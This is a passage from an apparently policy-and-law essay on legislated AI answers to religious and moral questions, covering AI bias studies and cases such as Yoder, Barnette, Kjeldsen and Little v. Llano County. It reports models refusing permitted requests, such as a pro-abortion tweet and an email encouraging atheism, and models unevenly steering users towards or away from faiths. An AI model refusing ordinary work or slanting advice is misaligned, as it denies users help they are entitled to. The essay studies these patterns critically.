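|---|---|---|---|
| State the majority's view | Hears that her Church is wrong | Agrees with the answer, but would hear the opposite in a state with the other majority | Hears an answer that doesn't fit her tradition, whichever side wins |
| Refuse | Loses little if she has a priest to ask | May have nobody comparable to ask | Loses little if she lives near a rabbi, and a lot if she doesn't |
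| List positions neutrally | Sees her Church's teaching offered as one opinion among several | Sees a view she considers harmful given equal space | May not find her position on the list |
| Answer from within her tradition | Gets the Church's answer, if the assistant knows she is Catholic | Gets an answer she already agrees with | Gets her tradition's answer, but with a higher risk of mistakes |
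| Give facts only | Gets no answer to her moral question | Gets no answer either, though the chosen facts may suit her | Learns about the medical risk, which matters in Jewish law, but not what follows from it |

The first rule is especially bad for the Orthodox Jew, because neither side of the political argument holds her view. If the state's majority changed, the assistant would stop contradicting the Catholic and start contradicting the progressive, but it would still contradict her.

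A refusal can take a side even when it looks even-handed. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models turn down requests, reproduces a reply from Meta's Llama 2 to a request for a tweet in favour of legal abortion. The model refused to write something that "promotes or glorifies abortion". Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku declined to write an email encouraging atheism, partly on the grounds that it might be propaganda. Both models are long out of date, but a law could bring such refusals back.

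Under a facts-only rule, someone still has to choose which facts to include. One legislature might choose the stages of fetal development, and another might choose the safety record of early abortion. South Dakota's required statement about a "living human being" is worded as a biological fact, but its opponents consider it a moral claim.

### How a neutral answer can take sides

Listing the positions seems the fairest of the five rules, but the wording of the list can favor one side. *Refusal Steering* (2025) gives a sample balanced answer on abortion. It credits the pro-choice side with arguments about autonomy, privacy and health, and the pro-life side with "religious or ethical objections to ending potential life". People who oppose abortion generally think the life is actual, so the word "potential" assumes that their main claim is false.

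Declining to take a position can have the same problem. In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026), a Claude model stays neutral on abortion on the grounds that it is "a complex and deeply personal issue". That description fits the view that the decision belongs to the woman better than the view that abortion involves a second person.

An answer can also treat a religious duty as a preference. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether advice from AI models upholds the user's faith. In one of its invented cases, a new employee has a client meeting that clashes with Friday congregational prayer, and he has decided to pray alone at his desk. A model called Inkling correctly explained that the Friday prayer is a distinct obligation in Islam, but then called missing it a "strategic choice".

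Kadous and colleagues think this reflects assumptions from secular counselling. Models tend to treat the user's own choice as the highest good, guilt as something to relieve, and vows as open to renegotiation. These are often good norms for a therapist, but together they form "a particular normative tradition that presents itself as neutral". This list of assumptions is the researchers' interpretation of failed conversations, which they have not formally tested. Neuman similarly argues that when answers emphasise rights, tolerance and inclusion, those values may be defensible, but calling them unbiased makes one morality the baseline for judging the rest.

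Models also apply different standards to religious and scientific claims. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence in various beliefs from 1 to 7. Their average ratings ranged from 2.1 to 3.4 for religious beliefs and from 5.5 to 6.1 for scientific ones. This isn't necessarily unfair, since a model that answers has to give some number.

Guan also found that people's confidence fell by 0.61 points when they imagined a trusted expert who shared their religious belief calling its mechanism "a mystery". When models played the same people, confidence barely changed, with averages between a fall of 0.25 and a rise of 0.09. In the models' answers, religious belief depended less on explanation than it did for the believers themselves. Such a model would give a poor account of the view of a Christian who thinks the resurrection happened and that evidence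 bears on it.

Better wording would solve part of the problem. Without endorsing the doctrine, an assistant can accurately report that Catholics consider abortion gravely wrong for everybody, and that they hold this as a truth rather than a personal preference. This won't satisfy a believer who wants the assistant to affirm the doctrine, but affirming it to everyone would impose her view on the other two women.

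### How current models treat religious users

Kadous and colleagues wrote 555 moral dilemmas based on eight traditions and tested five models on them. The user pushed back once in each conversation. Two AI judges then scored the advice from −1 (it runs against the tradition) to +1 (a wise member of the tradition would endorse it).

When the user's faith was unstated, Buddhist, Taoist and secular cases scored +0.45 on average, while Catholic and Sunni Muslim cases scored −0.03. One line identifying the user as a practising believer raised the Catholic and Sunni score to +0.40, and a page of guidance from the tradition raised it to +0.71. The models could mostly give these users suitable advice once their faith was stated. A law that required models to refuse or give only facts would prevent this.

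These scores are only as reliable as the judges and texts used to produce them. No human scored the answers, and experts reviewed samples from only three of the eight sets of cases.

One case resembles that of the woman with the dying father. The user is the medical proxy for a father with terminal cancer, and both siblings favour assisted dying. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra knew that the user was a practising Catholic, so it explained the Church's teaching and recommended palliative care. The judge scored this answer +1. The user then asked it to set the faith aside and give the sensible answer. It did, concluding that the father's own choice would carry very great weight, and its score fell to −1.

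Whether that was a failure is debatable. The benchmark measures faithfulness by the tradition's texts, not by the user's understanding of them, so it penalises the model for doing what the user asked. A Catholic bishop might agree with the judge, but a secular progressive would say the model had respected the user's decision.

AI models often leave out religion even where many people would expect them to mention it. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked 27 models 150 everyday questions on subjects such as grief, forgiveness and marriage. Only about 8% of the answers mentioned religion. The researchers chose the 150 questions from a pool of 343 because the models' answers to them differed most from what 1,125 surveyed Americans expected, so the result overstates how often models omit religion in general. One of the questions was about the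 age of the universe, and many users would welcome an answer of 13.8 billion years with no mention of a creation story.

Other models make the opposite error and bring up religion unnecessarily. Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok play financial advisers in 432 simulated conversations that stated the religion of both adviser and client. Depending on the model and the decision, only 12–18% of the answers were free of religious bias as the researchers defined it. Non-religious clients often received appeals to the adviser's faith. The two studies use nearly opposite standards, since Wingate and colleagues count silence about religion as an omission and Khan and colleagues count unnecessary mentions as bias. A statute that required or banned religious content for everyone would fail either non-religious or religious users.

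AI models favour some small faiths and disfavour others. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) told 20 models that a lifelong member of one religion felt drawn to another, and covered all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religions and non-religious positions. On average, the models favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured atheism, agnosticism and Jehovah's Witnesses. The odds that a model would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher for a Witness than for a Catholic, and about twice as high for an atheist as for a Catholic. The odds that it would encourage someone to join were 67% lower for the Witnesses than for Catholicism.

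Israelsen and colleagues decline to call these differences bias, because religions differ in what they demand of members. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user who was considering becoming a Witness that former members report high psychological costs of leaving. The warning may be fair, but a Witness would probably find it insulting. The models also disagreed about most of the religions. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 disfavoured Buddhism, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it. A Buddhist who dislikes one model's attitude can therefore switch to another, unless a law has fixed the answer for all of them.

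A model also has to know a tradition to answer from within it. *JaleesBench* (2026) cites a test of Islamic law in which the best model got 68% of the answers right and made things up in 21%. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on Islamic rulings varied between the Sunni schools of law and fell when the questions were in Arabic. Islam has well over a billion followers and an enormous literature, so models may well do worse with a sect that has a few thousand members and publishes little.

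No statute caused any of these biases. In a conservative state, a majority-set answer might treat the Catholic woman better than current models do, but treat the other two women worse.

### Governments that have restricted AI on religious or moral grounds

There seems to be no clear case of an elected legislature prescribing what an AI system must say about a religious or moral question. Turkey has come closest to restricting such answers. In July 2025, an Ankara court blocked some of Grok's content after prosecutors said it insulted President Erdoğan, the country's founder Atatürk, and religious values. Such insults are punishable by up to four years in prison, according to Cyprus Mail's *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). A legal scholar cited in Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) said the order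 concerned about 50 posts.

The court applied general insult laws, and its order protected a politician as well as a religion. The order shows that existing laws on religious offence can apply to AI. A company that wanted to avoid another order would have a reason to make its chatbot more deferential about Islam, and Turkish atheists would then get those answers too.

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines restricted Grok in early 2026, but these cases are poor examples of majority tyranny. Malaysia's regulator complained of "obscene" and "indecent" images, which sounds like moral disapproval, but it also complained of non-consensual images of women and minors, DW reports. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, warns against attributing the bans to religious conservatism, because other conservative societies faced similar harms and responded less aggressively.

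### Exemptions for religious objectors

A minority that can't defeat a law may still ask for an exemption from it. The leading American precedent is *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, and Amish parents refused to send their 14- and 15-year-olds after eighth grade. The Supreme Court sided with the parents, reasoning that more schooling would threaten a long-established religious way of life and that the state would gain little from another year or two.

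*Employment Division v. Smith* (1990) made religious exemptions from general laws much harder to win. Oregon had denied unemployment benefits to two men who lost their jobs for taking peyote, an illegal drug, in a Native American Church ceremony. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution's protection of religious exercise doesn't excuse people from a neutral law that applies to everyone. Justice Scalia accepted that leaving exemptions to legislatures would put less common religious practices at a disadvantage, and called this an unavoidable consequence of democratic government. Congress and many states have since passed statutes that give religious objectors more protection.

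A law that made every assistant give every user the same statement about abortion would probably count as neutral under *Smith*, so neither a Catholic nor an Orthodox Jew could claim a constitutional exemption on religious grounds alone. *Smith* does not protect a rule that assistants must call it irrational to refuse a blood transfusion for religious reasons, because that rule singles out a religious practice.

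The Supreme Court's *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) revived *Yoder* for parents. The school board in Montgomery County, Maryland, had added storybooks with LGBTQ characters to its lessons. It first let parents opt their children out, then stopped, saying this had become too burdensome. An appeals court had ruled that families would need to prove coercion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Bolsters Religious Rights in LGBTQ Book Case*. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 and ordered the board to allow opt-outs while the case continued. As the Congressional Research Service's *Free Exercise of Religion at School* (2025) explains, the test is whether the government "substantially interferes" with a child's religious development.

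Justice Sotomayor dissented. According to Religion News Service, she argued that "simply being exposed to beliefs contrary to your own" does not violate anyone's religious freedom, and that schools could not manage opt-outs from every relevant lesson.

If a public school gave its pupils an assistant that had to state the legislature's view of abortion, parents could make almost the same argument that won in *Mahmoud*. The precedent offers much less help outside school, for example to an adult who installs a private company's assistant, because it concerns young children, state teachers and parents' rights. A legislature could still write an opt-out into the law, perhaps as a setting that restores the company's ordinary answer.

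Sotomayor's practical objection would be weaker for AI assistants. A school has to find another room and another adult for a child who leaves the lesson, while an assistant needs only a setting. But users would find it harder to know what to opt out of. Justice Thomas noticed a similar problem in *Mahmoud*. According to Amy Howe of SCOTUSblog, he argued that the board had caused its own difficulty by including the books in everyday lessons. He feared that accepting its excuse would give schools "a playbook for evading the First Amendment". The effects of a legal duty that shaped an assistant's summaries, emails and medical advice would be even harder to separate. An opt-out would work only if the law defined which answers the duty affected and made companies label them.

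Religious exemptions also leave out people whose objections are moral but not religious. In *Yoder*, Chief Justice Burger wrote that a philosophical rejection of society's values, such as Thoreau's at Walden Pond, would not have earned the same protection. A secular progressive in a state that requires the abortion statement may object as deeply as any Catholic elsewhere, but she has no religious grounds for an exemption. Letting anyone opt out without giving a reason would be fairer, and believers would not have to declare their religion to a technology company.

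### Dissenters within a minority

Exempting a community can leave some of its own members worse off. Justice Douglas raised this worry in *Yoder*, where the court considered the parents' wishes more than the children's. In his view, "the children themselves have constitutionally protectible interests" (Foster, 2009, *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*). Three other justices explicitly disagreed with him. An Amish teenager who wanted to be a pianist or an astronaut, to use Douglas's examples, might need the schooling her parents had won the right to refuse.

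Suppose a sixteen-year-old from a family of Jehovah's Witnesses needs an operation and privately asks an assistant what could happen if she refuses a blood transfusion. If the law exempts her community's chosen assistant from majority-set answers, or lets her parents choose its answers, she may hear only the teaching she is beginning to doubt. A warning about Jehovah's Witnesses that a loyal member would resent could be what she needs if she is thinking of leaving.

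Even loyal members of a religious tradition disagree about what it teaches. Kadous and colleagues first tried to cover six Protestant families with one guide, and the average score ranged from +0.79 for Lutheran cases to +0.32 for Methodist ones. They then compared the answers of seven Protestant traditions to 50 ordinary pastoral questions and found real disagreement on 16% of them. Writing a single "Protestant answer" to one of those questions would make a new minority of the Protestants who disagree with it.

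It would help if the assistant followed a tradition only when the user asked it to. It would answer as a Catholic or a Jehovah's Witness might at her request, and stop when she told it to. It would not infer her religion from her name or treat her parents' choice of religion for her as permanent. The model that set the user's faith aside in the case of the dying father did roughly this.

There is also a case for a minimum that applies despite any exemption. *Yoder* is a loose precedent, since the Amish children had finished eight years of school before their exemption began. For AI, the minimum might be to answer anyone who asks about medical danger, abuse or a young person's legal rights. A sixteen-year-old could die if she does not know the risks of refusing a blood transfusion, and telling her does not stop the rest of her community from keeping their beliefs. The community could still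 object that this imposes secular priorities on it. The list of protected topics should be short, because the legislature would choose each one by majority vote.

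## Does the right to freedom of thought limit what a legislature may set?

The right to freedom of thought in international law gives the outvoted user part of what she wants. A legislature may not force her to hold a belief, punish her for one or make her reveal one, however large its majority. It is much less clear whether the right protects her from a legislature that only influences what her assistant tells her. The right covers secular convictions as well as religious ones, so it could help the progressive who has no religious grounds for an exemption.

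### Inner belief and its expression

The main source of the right is Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty the United Nations (1966) adopted. By 2024, 174 countries had ratified it, according to BYU's *ICCPR Article 18*. Article 18 guarantees freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and bans coercion that would impair anyone's freedom to choose a religion or belief. Article 19 adds a right to hold opinions without interference. American courts do not enforce the treaty directly, so a user in the United States would have to rely mainly on the First Amendment.

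The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, interpreted Article 18 in *General comment No. 22* (1993). It wrote that freedom of thought covers "all matters" and that states may never limit it, even in an emergency. States may restrict how people manifest a religion or belief, but only by law and only where necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or other people's rights. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights also makes inner freedom absolute but allows limits on its outward expression, as *Closed-Loop Brain Devices in Offender Rehabilitation* explains.

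A Catholic's belief that abortion is wrong is therefore beyond the state's reach. If her diocese built an assistant to teach that belief, the assistant would probably count as a manifestation of it, because the Committee includes religious schools and publications under that heading. A legislature might be able to make the assistant give accurate advice in a medical emergency, to protect health. It would have more trouble justifying a rule making the assistant call the doctrine immoral. The Committee wrote that restrictions meant to protect morals must not rest on the principles of a single tradition.

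But Article 18 doesn't require the state to be neutral. The Committee accepted that a country may have an official religion, and even an official ideology in its statutes, as long as this doesn't impair anyone's freedom of thought or lead to discrimination against people who disagree. An objector must therefore show more than that the legislature has written its own morality into law.

### What would violate the right

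The most detailed account comes from Ahmed Shaheed, who was then the UN's independent expert on freedom of religion or belief. Shaheed (2021), in *Freedom of thought*, collected four proposed elements of the right:

- freedom not to reveal one's thoughts
- freedom from punishment for one's thoughts
- freedom from impermissible alteration of one's thoughts, including by manipulation
- an environment that makes free thought possible

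The freedom not to reveal one's thoughts is another reason to let users turn off the majority's answers without explaining why. Shaheed heard of schools that excused children from religious instruction only if they affirmed another belief, in one example with a "certificate of atheism".

Record-keeping could also discourage people from asking questions. *The Autonomous Mind* (McCarthy-Jones, 2019) cites a study which found that internet searches for terms that might get someone into trouble with the government fell by 10% after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in June 2013. A law that made assistants record who asked about abortion might have a similar effect, even if it didn't change the assistants' answers.

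Alteration is the hardest element to define, because other people influence our thoughts all the time. The treaty's drafters did not regard "moral or intellectual persuasion" as coercion. Shaheed suggests separating persuasion from manipulation by asking whether the person consented, whether a reasonable person would notice the influence, and whether the influencer used superior power to promote one narrative and exclude others. Harm makes manipulation worse, but some commentators he cites think manipulation can violate the right without causing harm.

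The proposed duty to provide a good environment for thought could support a legislature's choices or limit them. It might support a law that stopped companies from secretly slanting their assistants. But some of the people Shaheed consulted feared that governments would use it to justify propaganda and control of information. A majority could defend a biased AI law as a way of helping citizens think clearly.

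### A flag salute and a sex education course

No elected legislature has clearly prescribed an AI system's moral answers, so courts have had few chances to rule on such a law. The closest precedents concern schools.

In January 1942, West Virginia's board of education ordered pupils to salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance. Jehovah's Witnesses refused because they believed saluting a flag broke the biblical command against bowing to images. Schools expelled their children, and the parents faced up to a $50 fine and 30 days in jail.

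In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that public schools could not force Jehovah's Witnesses to salute the flag. Justice Jackson wrote that no official may "prescribe what shall be orthodox" in matters of opinion or force citizens to confess their faith in it. Three years earlier, the court had upheld a compulsory salute and told dissenters to take their case to the public and the legislature. Jackson replied that fundamental rights "may not be submitted to vote". He also refused to make the right depend on religion, since many people who did not share the Witnesses' faith objected to the salute too.

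Jackson left the state many ways to influence children. It could require lessons in history and civics and encourage national unity through "persuasion and example", but it could not make a child declare a belief.

In *Kjeldsen v. Denmark* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights considered sex education that Denmark had made part of the compulsory subjects in state schools. Christian parents wanted to withdraw their children from the lessons, and the court ruled against them by six votes to one. It decided the case mainly under the right to education, which obliges states to respect parents' religious and philosophical convictions, but it also found no breach of Article 9.

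The judges reasoned that almost every school subject has some philosophical content, so schools could hardly function if parents could veto it. But the state had to convey information in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner" and could not "pursue an aim of indoctrination". The Danish lessons met this standard. They had a moral purpose, which included reducing abortions and venereal disease, but they didn't advocate a particular kind of sexual behaviour. The court also gave some weight to the parents' freedom to teach their children at home or use private schools that the state heavily subsidised.

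### Applying the indoctrination test to AI

Drawing on *Barnette* and *Kjeldsen*, a court could first ask whether an AI statute makes users affirm a belief. If it doesn't, the court could ask whether the statute has the assistant present contested questions in an objective, critical and pluralistic way or try to win acceptance for one answer. If users could easily find an assistant that the statute did not affect, this would count in the statute's favour but might not be enough to uphold it.

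The test extends both cases, neither of which concerned adults using a private company's product. Adults are less impressionable than schoolchildren, which might justify a looser standard. However, a state that runs schools has to choose a syllabus, but it has no comparable need to choose the answers in an adult's private conversations.

A law requiring assistants to explain the main positions on assisted dying would probably be compatible with the right to freedom of thought. The descriptions would not have to be perfectly neutral, since the Danish lessons weren't either. But the law might violate the right if the majority used its control of the list of positions to leave out or misdescribe one that many informed citizens hold.

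A second law might make every assistant endorse the majority's view of abortion. The narrow ruling in *Barnette* would not help a user who has to read the statement but not repeat it. It would help if she had to tick a box saying "I agree" before the assistant continued. Her case is stronger when the assistant puts the majority's wording into an email that she sends under her own name, though she can still delete it. Jackson's broader remark about orthodoxy describes this law well. The law would probably also fail the *Kjeldsen* part of the test, because it gives one answer to a contested question and leaves users without the alternatives that the Danish parents had.

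The state could reply that it is speaking openly, and that Article 18 permits official opinions. This reply would be much stronger if the assistant labelled the statement as the legislature's view and remained free to give other views. The law would then resemble the persuasion that Jackson allowed.

A third law might require developers to put the majority's preferred option first and leave out the option it dislikes, without telling users. This is the clearest violation of the three, because it promotes one answer and users cannot consent to an influence they don't know about. Publishing the statute might not solve this, because few people read statutes and Shaheed asks whether a reasonable person would notice the influence.

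An objector who relies on freedom of thought does not have to prove that AI changes many minds. Under *Kjeldsen*, the state may not aim to indoctrinate, whether or not it succeeds. The Human Rights Committee likewise condemned policies with the same "intention or effect" as coercion. The state would therefore have a weak defence if it pointed out that eight weeks of covert persuasion moved average opinion by only about 1 point.

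However, a test based on aims can miss sincere bias. A court would struggle to find that legislators meant a general duty of "truth-seeking" to indoctrinate if they honestly thought the duty was neutral.

### Is the right too vague to use?

McCarthy-Jones, who wants a stronger right, admits that nobody has settled what counts as a thought or what violates the freedom to have one. Even the rule against punishing thoughts causes disagreement. He describes a case in which a convicted sex offender, no longer on probation, went to a park, had sexual thoughts about the children there and left. The city of Lafayette, Indiana, banned him from its parks. Three appeal judges held that the ban punished "pure thought", but the full court restored it, reasoning that the city was responding to his actions.

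Courts have also rarely applied the right. Shaheed found that the Human Rights Committee, with one possible exception, had decided complaints about freedom of thought under other rights. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz told him it was "the only human right without any real application". McCarthy-Jones thinks this is because lawyers assumed that nobody could reach into a mind. According to an opinion in a 1942 Supreme Court case, even the most tyrannical government was "powerless to control the inward workings of the mind". If courts neglected the right for that reason, new technology is a good reason to revive it, but judges would still need a rule for deciding cases.

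McCarthy-Jones proposes that the right should protect mental autonomy, which includes control over one's own attention and the ability to examine a first impulse before acting on it. This gives judges something more definite to look for. On this approach, a law that makes an assistant hide an option is worse than one that makes it argue openly against the option, because the woman with the dying father can reconsider an argument her assistant makes but not an option it leaves out.

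The most basic objection is that all information shapes thought, so a right against having one's thoughts altered would forbid teaching, advertising and ordinary conversation. The human rights lawyer Susie Alegre, who drew attention to the right's importance for digital technology in 2017, distinguishes legitimate persuasion from unlawful manipulation. She suggested that any technology "designed to manipulate the way we think or feel" would be impermissible, though she left the exact line for later work. Her distinction answers the objection in principle, because it makes legality depend on the method of influence, not on whether someone's mind changed. It doesn't settle whether a slanted list of options that contains no lies is manipulation.

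McCarthy-Jones also argues that some internet searches are themselves a form of thought. He draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who hold that a tool can be part of someone's mind if she uses it constantly, can reach it easily and automatically accepts the information it provides. If an AI assistant met these conditions, a law that changed its answers would directly change the user's thinking. But someone who asks a chatbot for a second opinion doesn't automatically accept the reply. The argument would also mean that many ordinary software updates interfere with thought. Shaheed is wary of giving absolute protection to records such as search histories, which the right to privacy already covers to some extent.

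### Recent proposals for AI

*Law, neuroscience, and authenticity by design*, a later article from April 2026, defines freedom of thought more narrowly and precisely, as protection from outside coercion in forming beliefs. It uses "cognitive autonomy" as the general term for making independent judgements online. Under these definitions, a law that slanted answers without coercing anyone might reduce a user's cognitive autonomy without violating her freedom of thought.

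Ligthart (2025), in *Enslaving Minds*, argues that manipulation is the wrong standard for an absolute right, because such a right allows no justifications and some manipulation, such as a government nudge towards vaccination, may be justified. He explores exploitation as an alternative, because it is already the basis for international law's absolute ban on slavery. He borrows three conditions from the legal scholar Marija Jovanovic: the exploiter abuses a vulnerability, gains excessively at the victim's expense, and does so over a period of time.

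A law that steered grieving families away from assisted dying might abuse a vulnerability and could last for years. But it is hard to say what gain would be excessive when the majority gets agreement instead of money. Most laws on AI answers would probably not meet Ligthart's standard. They could still interfere with the right to mental integrity, which European law protects as part of private life, but the state may argue that its reasons outweigh that interference, which it could not do if the right were absolute.

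Ligthart also discusses a proposal by Keese and Leiser that suits legislated AI values better. They would consider whether the manipulation is concealed, whether the victim is vulnerable and less powerful, whether it targets serious convictions, and how often and how long it continues. A hidden rule that steers users' views on abortion could do badly on all four. An openly labelled statement would do much better, at least on concealment.

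The European Union has already legislated on part of this concern. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal manipulation since February 2025. The act also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in ways that could cause significant harm. Ligthart notes that this ban covers only vulnerabilities linked to age, disability or social and economic circumstances, so grief alone would not qualify someone for protection.

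Developers could also put freedom of thought into the rules that an AI system follows. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives several versions of such a rule. One requires responses to "uphold the principles" of freedom of thought, while another targets responses that directly restrict, prohibit or coerce. An assistant that quietly left assisted dying off a list would arguably break the first version but could claim to comply with the second version's ban on direct coercion.

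## What do free speech and library book cases say about access to AI answers?

American courts have ruled for decades on what people may read, though they have said little about freedom of thought. Under those rulings, a legislature probably has wide freedom to choose the answers of an assistant the state runs or buys. It has much less freedom to stop people from getting other answers from a private company's assistant, if AI answers count as speech. Courts have not settled whether they do.

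### The right to receive information

Free speech includes a right to receive information, which protects access to what others are willing to say and which listeners can claim themselves. The Supreme Court recognised this right in *Martin v. City of Struthers* (1943), after Jehovah's Witnesses challenged a city's ban on handing out leaflets door to door. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, quotes the court's objection to substituting "the judgment of the community" for each resident's own. Each householder can therefore decide whether to listen to the Witnesses, even if most of the town dislikes having them at the door.

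In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law under which the post office delivered foreign "communist political propaganda" only to people who confirmed that they wanted it. The law in effect set a default that anyone could change by asking, but the Court held that having to ask burdened readers' First Amendment rights. A default that a majority sets by law for AI answers might therefore be unconstitutional even if users can change it. The parallel is imperfect, since asking a government office for communist literature in the 1960s took more courage than changing a setting in a private app. The parallel would be closer if the law made companies record who had changed the setting.

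In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled for a man prosecuted for possessing obscene material at home, writing that a state has "no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house", what to read or watch. A woman who privately asks an AI assistant about her pregnancy could similarly argue that the state has no business restricting the answers she may read.

In all three cases, the government interfered with a person's access to a private source. The question in the library cases is whether the right also covers material that the government itself supplies.

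### Why *Pico* settled so little

In *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), students challenged a school board that had removed books from school libraries. Five justices voted for the students, but for different reasons. Three relied on the right to receive information. They would have let a board remove books that were "pervasively vulgar" or educationally unsuitable, but not books whose ideas it wanted to keep from students. Justice Blackmun supported the students without accepting that the state has any duty to provide ideas. Justice White thought the case needed more facts and gave no opinion on the First Amendment.

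When no opinion has a majority, lower courts follow the narrowest reasoning among the justices who supported the result. In *Pico*, that was Justice White's opinion, which decided nothing about free speech. Three federal appeals courts have therefore concluded that *Pico* is not binding precedent on the First Amendment, according to the Eighth Circuit's decision in *Penguin Random House, LLC v. Robbins* (2026). People who sue over removed books often rely on a test that only three justices endorsed.

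### Seventeen books in Llano County

*Little v. Llano County*, decided by the Fifth Circuit in 2025, began in a Texas county of about 21,000 people, where officials removed 17 books from the public library after residents complained. Seven were comic children's books such as *Larry the Farting Leprechaun*. Most of the others dealt with sex and puberty, gay or transgender teenagers, or the history of American racism. Seven library users sued in April 2022.

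County officials testified that the library was only weeding, the routine work of discarding books that are damaged, outdated or seldom borrowed. The plaintiffs called this a pretext, noting that the county had dissolved its library board and created a new one that included four of the people who had complained. A trial judge found that the officials mainly wanted to keep people from certain views, and ordered all 17 books back onto the shelves. A three-judge appeal panel reduced the number to eight, because the two judges who ruled for the plaintiffs disagreed about the other nine.

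The full court then reheard the case, and in May 2025 it dismissed the free speech claims by 10 votes to 7. Judge Kyle Duncan's opinion gave two separate grounds.

All ten judges in the majority joined the first holding, that nobody can use the right to receive information to challenge a library's choice of books. The earlier cases protected people who wanted to hear from a private speaker, and none entitled anyone to information from the government. Duncan added that a right to stop removals would lead to a right to demand purchases. He also thought judges would have no workable test, because calling a book "inaccurate" often amounts to disliking its viewpoint. The plaintiffs had conceded that their view would bar a library from removing a Klansman's book because it disliked his racism. Removing a library's copy also stops nobody from buying the book or borrowing it elsewhere.

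The second ground was government speech, the US doctrine that the state may choose its own message without being neutral between viewpoints. Duncan compared a library to a museum, which expresses itself by selecting other people's paintings. Only seven of the 17 judges joined this part, so government speech is not the court's holding, although people often describe it that way. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy counted the seven votes correctly in *Fifth Circuit*, its report on the day of the ruling, but later attributed the government speech conclusion to the whole majority (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

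Judge Stephen Higginson's dissent would have kept *Pico*'s rule against removing books to suppress ideas and sent the case to trial. He thought the rule should apply even more strongly to public libraries than to schools, because it isn't the government's role to instruct adults. That matters for AI because a general law on assistants would mostly affect adults. But the majority gave a good reason not to expect libraries to be neutral. A handbook from the American Library Association advises librarians to discard books with stereotypes or outdated thinking, which also means choosing between viewpoints.

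The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 8 December 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Little v. Llano County*. Such a refusal is not an endorsement of the lower court's ruling, so the ruling binds courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The American Library Association predicts in *Supreme Court refuses to hear Little v. Llano County* (2025) that the ruling will significantly restrict the freedom to read in those states.

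### Iowa and Florida

An Iowa law, Senate File 496, requires public schools to remove library books that describe or depict a sex act. Education Week (2024) reports that in August 2024 the Eighth Circuit rejected the state's argument that choosing school library books is government speech. The court doubted that the public would see adding or removing a book as government speech. Judge Duncan later replied in *Llano* that a library speaks by selecting books, not through the words in them.

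In April 2026, a unanimous panel of the Eighth Circuit ruled for Iowa without deciding the government speech question. The panel instead treated a school library as part of the curriculum. Schools may restrict speech they sponsor if the restriction is "reasonably related to legitimate pedagogical concerns", and the judges found that the ban on books depicting sex acts met this standard. The ruling lifted an order that had blocked the law, but the case continues. The publishers filed an amended complaint on 27 July, according to BookBrowse's *PRH initiates new phase of Iowa book ban case*.

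The two approaches differ most when a state has a partisan motive. If library shelves are government speech, the state doesn't need an educational reason for its choices. Bloomberg Law's *Book Removal Is ‘Government Speech,’ Florida Tells 11th Circuit* (2026) reports that Florida's lawyers accepted this implication at an appeal hearing in April 2026, saying the state could legally fill school libraries with only Republican authors. Under the Iowa standard, the state would have to find an educational purpose for doing so, which would be difficult.

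The hearing was an appeal from the Middle District of Florida's *Penguin Random House LLC v. Gibson* (2025). A Florida law, House Bill 1069, requires schools to remove a book within five school days if someone objects that it is pornographic or describes sexual conduct. Two students went to their school libraries, one for Jack Kerouac's *On the Road* and the other for Toni Morrison's *The Bluest Eye*, and neither book was on the shelf. The judge ruled for the publishers, authors and families who had sued. According to Publishers Weekly's *Tango Plaintiffs Plan an Appeal to the 11th Circuit*, the judge found parts of the law unconstitutionally vague and rejected the government speech argument.

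The Capitolist's *Florida book ban challenge lawsuits reach appellate courts* reports that another federal judge in Florida, Allen Winsor, accepted that argument in a separate case over the Escambia County school board's removal of *And Tango Makes Three*, a picture book about two male penguins who raise a chick. The book's authors have asked the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, to overturn his decision.

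In October 2026, the Eleventh Circuit decided a narrower question about the same board in *PEN American Center, Inc. v. Escambia County School District*. The plaintiffs say the board removed books for ideological reasons, and they want to question its members under oath. The members invoked legislative privilege, which protects lawmakers from having to testify about their legislative acts. The court ruled that the members must testify because they acted as administrators when they applied an existing policy to particular books. The privilege still covers their adoption of the policy, according to Law360's *Florida Board Must Testify In Book Ban Suit, 11th Circ. Says*.

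The same division could matter for a law on AI answers. Legislators who voted for the law could probably refuse to explain why, which would make it harder to prove that they meant to indoctrinate anyone, but officials who decided that a particular answer broke it might have to testify.

### When the state supplies the assistant

*Llano*'s first ground suggests that citizens cannot use the right to receive information to challenge what a state's own chatbot leaves out. The government speech argument also fits a state chatbot better than a library, because people would reasonably take answers on a state website as the state's own, whereas they don't think the county wrote the novels they borrow. If a public library offers an ordinary commercial chatbot on its computers, choosing that product is more like choosing a book.

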